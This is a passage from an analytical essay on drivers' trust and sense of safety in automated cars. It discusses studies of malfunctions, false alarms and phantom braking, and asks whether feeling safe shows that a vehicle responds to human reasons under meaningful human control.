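| Study 1, malfunction | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Study 2, malfunction, little information | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
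| Study 2, malfunction, explained beforehand | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

In the first study, the group that experienced the malfunction had gained 0.65 points of trust over the first three automated overtaking manoeuvres. They then lost 0.63 points after one malfunction, which fits the asymmetry principle that trust is lost faster than it is gained. However, they regained all of the lost trust after the next overtaking manoeuvre, which is faster than the principle predicts.

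Quick recovery may have been reasonable here, because the car detected the problem and stopped safely. The explanation in the second study was that reflections from a large white surface, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors. A car that pulls over when this happens is far less dangerous than one that drives on. Drivers who see it stop safely learn that the car has a weakness and that its safety procedure works.

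The explanation appears to have prevented the drop in trust, but the evidence is weak. Trust fell significantly in the group with little information but not in the group that received the explanation, which doesn't show that the two groups differed significantly. The groups also had only 11 and 12 people. Kraus et al. note that they tested only single malfunctions with rather mild consequences, and they recommend testing repeated and high-risk ones.

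In the first study, the car also issued two takeover requests because it had reached a limit. Trust recovered after the first request but not after the second, whether or not the car had malfunctioned between them. Repeated requests might therefore do more lasting damage to trust than one mild failure, although only a short stretch of automated driving followed the second request.

Ebinger and colleagues tested a more alarming failure. On their participants' third drive, the car twice swerved into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. This happened early in the drive for half of the participants and late for the other half. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, but the difference was not significant. In the studies by Kraus et al., average trust fell by only 8% to 11% in the groups without a full explanation.

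We can't conclude that the greater danger caused the greater fall. The swerving car gave no warning, while the other car announced its malfunction. The participants and questions also differed, and Ebinger's participants had just completed the drive in the rain. Researchers could isolate the effect of severity by staging the same swerve with the next lane empty for one group and occupied for another.

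Trust fell immediately after the swerves and recovered more slowly, but it recovered fully within a drive of about 15 minutes and 33 kilometres. Drivers watched the road more when the car first swerved and soon went back to their videos. Their trust kept rising after that, although Ebinger and colleagues could not tell whether trust and monitoring really recover at different speeds. If they do, drivers watch the road more closely after a frightening failure for even less time than their trust ratings suggest.

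The researchers think drivers need help recalibrating their trust, partly because drivers who hesitate to use a working system lose its benefits for a while. Such help makes sense if the cause of the failure is gone. But if the car could swerve again, full trust after 33 kilometres is far too much. In the example with the two cars, a failure would still count heavily against the car after 20 clean miles, because offsetting it takes about 25,600 clean miles.

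The participants may have thought that the researchers had staged the failure, or that it was over. They also had little reason to carry their doubts from one drive to the next, because the researchers had told them that each drive used a different version of the system. Owners whose car swerved on a real motorway might take much longer to trust it again.

Two other experiments found quick changes in trust. Seet, Harvy and colleagues (2022) introduced malfunctions into a simulated car in Level 3 and Level 5 modes, and people reported less trust immediately after the malfunction at Level 5. *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021) used sequences of 20 videos, some of which showed the automation failing. People's trust in the situation differed sharply between a video with a failure and the videos just before and after it, and this also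 held when two failures came in a row. These quick changes make sense if people are rating the situation in front of them, but they are weak evidence of how much people trust the car in general.

### Missed hazards and false alarms

Warning systems can fail by missing a real hazard or by raising a false alarm. A miss is usually more dangerous, but drivers are more likely to notice a false alarm. If a car gives 100 false alarms and misses two hazards in a year, and the driver is looking away during one of the misses, the driver will know about 100 false alarms and one miss. Their trust may depend more on how annoying the warnings are than on how often the car misses a hazard.

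*Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Avetisyan, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023) tested false alarms and missed hazards because earlier studies had found that both reduce trust. In a simulator, 70 students played Tetris in a Level 3 car and rated their trust every 25 seconds. Each student met eight events, such as deer on the road or a bus stopping suddenly. One group received a correct request to take over at every event. In another group, four of the eight requests were false alarms, and in a third, the car missed four of the eight hazards.

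The researchers used a clustering program to sort the students into three profiles. Trust grew during the drive among the 31 "believers", rose and fell with the latest experience among the 23 "oscillators", and was low or falling among the 16 "disbelievers". This suggests that the same failure could affect people very differently. However, the 48 sorting features included the car's performance, so a student's profile may partly describe the car they were given. The profiles also cannot show whether misses or false alarms reduced trust more.

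The experiment also made misses less dangerous than they would be on the road. The researchers told the students in that group that the car might fail to detect obstacles, and an emergency stop could prevent a collision if a driver did not take control in time. People whose car unexpectedly fails to detect a deer and hits it would presumably lose more trust.

### When ordinary mismatches matter

One objection to giving harmless mismatches little weight is that they can reveal a fault that later kills somebody. Suppose a car's display keeps losing a trailer parked beside the road. This does no harm while the trailer is out of the way, but if the car would also lose a trailer across its lane, the same fault could cause a fatal crash. Makers and regulators should therefore sort mismatches by cause as well as consequence. Drivers usually can't identify the cause, so they may dismiss a harmless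 mismatch that an engineer would investigate at once.

Phantom braking is another difficult case, because it often does no harm but can cause a rear-end crash. If a car brakes for nothing 20 times a year, and one time in 1,000 this leads to a crash that does $20,000 of damage, the expected loss is $400 a year, compared with the $18 a year that odd lane choices cost a wary driver in the earlier illustration. This is less than the loss from failing to brake for lorries, but far too much for phantom braking to be considered harmless.

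Phantom braking can also do harm by lowering trust. According to *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023), failures and conflicts may reduce trust until people refuse to use a system. If the system in this example otherwise saves its driver $600 a year in expected crash losses, a driver who switches it off to escape the phantom braking will be $200 a year worse off. Their distrust would be understandable, since they feel every false braking but never see the crashes the system prevents.

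A mismatch can lead to a crash even when the car is driving normally, because the driver's reaction can be dangerous. In the experiment by Payre and colleagues, the car had been driving normally, but one driver took over after the ransom demand appeared and crashed about four seconds later. A single crash in a simulator can't show how common this is.

A dangerous mismatch can also seem benign if it is easy to correct. Some Tesla drivers felt safe when their car braked late because they could brake themselves. An attentive driver may be right to feel safe. But if a car fails to brake 10 times a year and the driver misses 1% of these failures, one goes uncorrected every ten years on average.

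But the driver may take this good record as a sign that the car brakes well and start to look away. If they then miss 20% of the failures, two a year go uncorrected, even though the car drives as it did before.

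## Whether feeling safe shows that a vehicle responds to human safety reasons

A driver who relaxes because the car has always stopped is drawing a conclusion about its braking. It is tempting to go further and treat the driver's feeling as evidence of meaningful human control. The argument would run like this:

1. The driver feels safe in the car.
2. Therefore the car does what the driver has reason to want.
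3. Therefore the car meets the tracking condition.

Both conclusions can be false even if the driver feels safe. The feeling may come from a friendly voice or from the driver keeping a foot over the brake, rather than from how the car drives. Even if the car's driving is the cause, the driver may want something they have no good reason to want. A car that serves its driver well may also endanger someone else, or may have behaved well only by luck.

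In the dissertation's concluding chapter, Suryana defends the weaker claim that perceived safety is a "partial behavioural proxy" for whether the car responds to the driver's safety reasons. Suryana thinks the proxy works only in safety-critical situations, because drivers often don't mind a harmless mismatch. This restriction makes the proxy hard to use, because researchers would first have to establish that a situation was critical, and a recording good enough for that would usually also show what the car did. The Tesla driver felt safe even though the car slowed too late for stop signs, which suggests that the proxy can fail in critical situations too.

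### Wanting a short gap and having reason to want it

The tracking condition is about reasons, but people disagree about what a reason is. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) distinguishes two meanings. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing something. A motivating reason is what moves a person to act, which on one influential view is a belief combined with a desire. In Veluwenkamp's example, Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If it stays dry, she had a motivating reason to take the umbrella but no normative one.

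Drivers can make the same kind of mistake about the gap to the car ahead. Suppose that a driver likes to follow 12.5 metres behind another car at 25 metres per second, a headway of half a second. If the car ahead brakes hard and the car behind then brakes equally hard, they will avoid a collision only if the gap is at least

speed × reaction time.

An automated system that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs 7.5 metres, so a gap of 12.5 metres is enough. If the system misses the braking and the driver takes a second to react, the car needs 25 metres. A driver who believes that the system never misses a braking car will feel safe at 12.5 metres, but that belief may be wrong. Another driver may know about the risk but give it too little weight because they care more about stopping other cars from cutting in. In both cases, a car that keeps the short gap does what its driver wants, even though the driver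 has reason to want a longer one.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because its idea of control comes from theories of moral responsibility. According to these theories, people with an irresistible addiction act on their own beliefs and desires but are not in control, because they can't act on the good reasons they have to stop. Similarly, a car that carried out its driver's every wish might be unable to respond to the driver's good reasons for wanting something else.

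Other researchers count intentions and plans as reasons. If they are right, a driver's comfort is much better evidence that the vehicle responds to the driver's reasons, because drivers usually know what they intend. The 2024 study of Tesla drivers was close to this view, since it counted a reason as tracked when the car did what the driver expected. Veluwenkamp accepts that one could define meaningful human control this way, but then its supporters could no longer rely on theories of responsibility to justify it.

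Some reasons also apply to anyone in the same circumstances. Veluwenkamp's example is driving carefully to avoid accidents. On that view, a driver who does not care about a cyclist still has reason to want the car to leave the cyclist plenty of room. The driver's comfort is weak evidence of whether the car does so.

### A passenger, a cyclist and a double yellow line

The cyclist can want something quite different from the person in the car. For *Reasons and principles for automated vehicle decisions in ethically ambiguous everyday scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 experts about such a conflict. Twelve worked in academia and six in industry, mostly in the Netherlands, the United States and Britain.

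The researchers described a passenger on the way to an important meeting in an automated car. The car comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but a solid double yellow line forbids crossing into it. The passenger wants to arrive on time, the cyclist wants a safe distance from the car, and the policymaker responsible for the road wants everyone to stay in their lanes. Each of the three obvious manoeuvres fails one of them:

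| What the car does | Passenger arrives on time | Cyclist has enough room | Car obeys the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays behind the cyclist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Overtakes within its own lane | Yes | No | Yes |
| Overtakes in the opposite lane | Yes | Yes | No |

The passenger could feel safe during all three. Squeezing past within the lane is the most dangerous for the cyclist, but the passenger is inside the car and at little risk. Passengers sometimes react to danger to other people, as they did in the simulator when a car approached a crossing pedestrian in a dynamic style. But a cyclist beside the car is easy to overlook, especially for someone reading notes for a meeting.

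Of the 18 experts, 17 ranked the aims of the cyclist, the policymaker and the passenger by importance. Twelve put the cyclist first and five put the policymaker first. None put the passenger first, although passengers are the people whose feelings researchers most often measure. The remaining expert refused to rank the aims, arguing that legal and safety obligations, not preferences, should decide what the car does.

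However, Suryana and colleagues wrote the three aims themselves, without asking any cyclists, and the only wish they gave the passenger was to be punctual. Experts who ranked that wish last might have ranked the passenger higher if the passenger had wanted to avoid a head-on collision.

The rankings do not settle what the car should do either. The published totals imply that ten experts ranked the passenger last and seven ranked the policymaker last. If the car should satisfy each expert's top two parties, ten rankings favour staying behind the cyclist and seven favour crossing the line. But when the experts discussed the scenario, only one, a specialist in automated vehicle law, said outright that the car should stay behind, while several said it should overtake.

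Some experts thought that staying behind the cyclist would avoid a risky manoeuvre. Others thought that overtaking would be safer because a car close behind can make a cyclist anxious and a slow car can disrupt traffic. Suryana and colleagues conclude that the car should put the safety of vulnerable road users first and obey the law by default. They would let it break a traffic rule only if doing so was fully safe and served the public, not just the passenger.

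Suryana also proposes a way to stop a car from ignoring anyone. A program would score each possible path by how well it serves each person's reasons, weight the scores, and penalise any set of weights that gives anyone a weight of zero. But a person with a small weight could still be outweighed every time, so someone would have to check which paths the car chose.

### What the car would have done otherwise

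A car that has served everyone well may still not be responding to their reasons. Suppose two cars each pass the same cyclist every morning with 1.5 metres to spare. One detects the cyclist and steers to keep that distance. The other follows a recorded path, as the automated steering did in George and colleagues' simulator, and leaves the same gap only because the cyclist happens to ride in the same place every day.

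Passengers in both cars have the same experience, so a hundred such mornings provide no evidence about which car they are in. If the cyclist rides a metre further out one morning to avoid a drain, the car that detects cyclists will move over and the other will pass with half a metre to spare. If this happens on one morning in 50, there is an 87% chance that it will happen at least once in 100 mornings (1 − 0.98^100), but the passenger would have to be looking to notice whether the car moves over.

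Testing the tracking condition therefore requires changing a relevant fact. Under the standard that Fischer and Ravizza set for people, as Veluwenkamp describes it, whatever produces a person's actions must recognise the relevant reasons in many circumstances and make the person act on some of them in some circumstances. That may be enough to hold a person responsible, but it is too lenient as a safety standard for cars, because a car that detected nearly every cyclist but moved over for only a third of them might meet it.

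Engineers can also try to design cars to respond to people's reasons. Suryana's design adds a supervisory program that continually scores how well the car's behaviour fits those reasons, and makes the car replan when the score falls below a threshold. This improves on a fixed path because the plan can change with the situation. But the car responds to people's reasons only if the scores represent those reasons correctly. Suryana chose the mathematical functions behind the scores for clarity, has tested them only in a fairly simple overtaking scenario, and recommends experiments to calibrate them.

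### When the reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski (2025) argues in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that there may be no right action for the car's behaviour to match, contrary to what we have assumed so far. Weighing people's reasons against each other may not show that any single action is preferable. Kozlovski calls this reasons underdetermination and argues that it makes both the tracking and the tracing condition harder to meet.

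Staying behind the cyclist respects the law and crossing into the empty lane saves time, and there may be no common scale on which to compare them. If the two options were exactly equally good, saving the passenger another ten seconds would make crossing better. If ten more seconds make no difference to which is preferable, the options aren't tied, and the reasons leave them unranked.

A passenger's feelings can't show whether the car responds to human safety reasons. One passenger may feel uneasy when the car crosses the line, and another when a queue builds up behind it. Crossing the line and letting a queue build up could both be acceptable, so neither feeling would show that the car had failed to respond to a reason.

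Even when reasons underdetermine what a car should do, they can still rule out some actions. Squeezing past the cyclist can be wrong even if nothing settles the choice between the other two manoeuvres. Regulators could therefore require a car to avoid the options that the reasons rule out, and either leave the remaining choice to the manufacturer or settle it with a rule. If there were a rule, whoever chose it could answer for it, which would help with tracing.

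Experts may disagree because they are imagining different facts, so their disagreement does not prove underdetermination. One expert in the cyclist study thought that British law allows drivers to overtake a cyclist travelling below 10 mph. Others assumed that the driver could take over if the car refused to cross the line. If the researchers had specified these details, the experts might have disagreed less.

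### What drivers can tell us that the car cannot

Drivers' reports are still valuable evidence because drivers know their own aims better than an engineer looking at a recording does. If someone brakes before a junction, only they can say whether they feared that the car would not stop, disliked its timing or wanted to let a friend out.

People also notice things that a specification omits. For example, one Tesla driver noticed that the car kept to its lane but passed too close to parked vehicles. Discomfort can also affect safety directly. One expert told Suryana and colleagues that a car should keep its passengers comfortable so that they don't get confused and override it unnecessarily.

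A driver has to supervise the car based on what they believe about it. A driver who is sure that the car has detected a lorry will not brake for it, even if the car has missed it. To judge whether the driver and car are safe together, researchers therefore need to know what the driver believes, even if the belief is wrong.

Reports matter even more for the tracing condition, because it depends on what people understand about their own role. A camera can show that a driver is looking at the road, but not that the driver accepts responsibility. In the simulator, average ratings of responsibility did not differ significantly between the two ways of sharing the steering. But in their comments, some participants said the shared steering had forced responsibility on them by pushing against their hands, while others said they felt only partly responsible when the automation steered by itself.

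A person's report can't show that the whole tracing condition holds. Drivers may sincerely accept responsibility and still be unable to react in time. The person who meets the condition may also be a designer nobody has interviewed. And people who supervise automation often see only part of the situation and tend to accept what the system does, according to *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*. Their confidence may therefore reflect the system's decision rather than an independent check on it.

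In a supervised car, feeling safe may even count against tracing. In the Tesla interviews, Suryana found that drivers felt more responsible and more ready to intervene when they perceived risk than during routine, low-risk driving. In a proposition accompanying the dissertation, Suryana goes further and claims that the only way to keep human operators feeling responsible is to make sure they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous.

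"The only way" is too strong, because the drivers interviewed were describing their own habits and nobody tested the alternatives. But if the proposition is even partly right, a manufacturer that makes its drivers feel safer could also make them supervise the car less well. A high rating for perceived safety could then be a warning sign in a Level 2 car, although it would be good news in a driverless taxi, where the passenger has nothing to supervise.

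### What recorded driving can and cannot show

Vehicles can record steering forces, reaction times and interventions without asking the driver anything. Suryana concludes that such data are necessary but not sufficient for assessing meaningful human control. In Suryana's view, researchers can use them to infer whether the car responded to the driver's reasons at a particular moment, but not whether the driver felt responsible.

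The evidence for the inference about reasons is weaker than the concluding chapter suggests. Suryana writes there that the recorded measures were closely linked to how much control drivers felt they had and how well they understood the car, but the dissertation's simulator chapter reports no significant relationship between any recorded measure and how well drivers felt they understood the car.

Drivers felt less understood when the car's steering conflicted with theirs, but even a reliable measure of this conflict would not show whether the driver or the car was right. The driver was right to resist when the automation steered towards the motorcyclist, but the recorded conflict could look much the same if a drowsy driver drifted towards a motorcyclist and the car correctly pushed back.

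Suryana's more useful conclusion is that researchers should analyse individual events. An average over a whole drive can hide the two seconds when the driver had to push the wheel hard. Suryana recommends starting with a situation where the automation's behaviour is likely to conflict with the driver's aims, then choosing questions and measurements to suit it.

George and colleagues came close to this, but their participants could not brake and did not rate the encounter with the motorcyclist separately. Nobody gave the motorcyclist's point of view, which would have required a second person in the simulation. A better experiment would add all three and vary the hazard to test whether the car's behaviour changes with it.

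### Testing one late stop

An example of late braking shows what each kind of evidence contributes. Suppose an automated car approaches a stop sign at 15 metres per second while a cyclist waits to cross. The driver expects the car to start braking 60 metres before the line. When it still hasn't braked at 40 metres, the driver brakes and stops at the line, then rates their sense of safety at 9 out of 10.

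The rating fits two very different cars. One had detected the sign and planned to brake at 30 metres, while the other had missed the sign altogether:

| Evidence | Car that planned to brake at 30 metres | Car that missed the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's rating | 9 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |
| Recorded data | Sign detected and braking planned | No sign detected |
| Cyclist's account | "I waited because it wasn't slowing" | "I waited because it wasn't slowing" |
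| Repeat on a test track without the driver braking | Stops at the line | Crosses the line at 15 metres per second |

The recording can distinguish the two cars only if it includes what the software detected and planned, because a record of speed alone would show the driver's braking in both cases. The repeat on a test track is more direct, but one successful stop is weak evidence. If the car stops in all of ten independent repeats, we can be 95% confident only that it misses at most about 26% of such signs (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

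Researchers would then have to change the relevant facts. They could put a temporary stop sign at a junction that normally has none, to find out whether the car responds to signs or only to a stored map. They could also make the road slippery. If the car can then slow by only 3 m/s², it needs 37.5 metres to stop. If it still starts braking only 30 metres from the line, it will cross the line at about 6.7 metres per second (24 km/h). Its stop on the dry road would have looked competent even though the car was not responding to the road's grip.

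The driver's explanation matters as much as the rating. Researchers should ask for it as soon as the car has stopped, because drivers in the Dutch road study often forgot to report risk while driving. Of two drivers who both rate the car 9 out of 10, one might say, "I knew it would stop, but I like to brake earlier," and the other, "I didn't think it would stop, but my foot was ready." If the car had missed the sign, the first driver overtrusted it and the second supervised it well.

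The cyclist's account adds a problem that we would not learn about from the driver or the test track. Even if the car would always have stopped at the line, the cyclist could not tell this when the car was 40 metres away and not slowing. Braking earlier would have let the cyclist cross with confidence, but it would also have delayed the passenger slightly, and the law may require only that the car stop.

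Tests can establish when the car brakes and what makes it brake earlier or later, but not how much time the passenger should give up to reassure the cyclist. Suryana acknowledges that choosing whose reasons count, how much weight they get and what score is acceptable requires value judgements, and does not think regulators should use the proposed scores in their present form.
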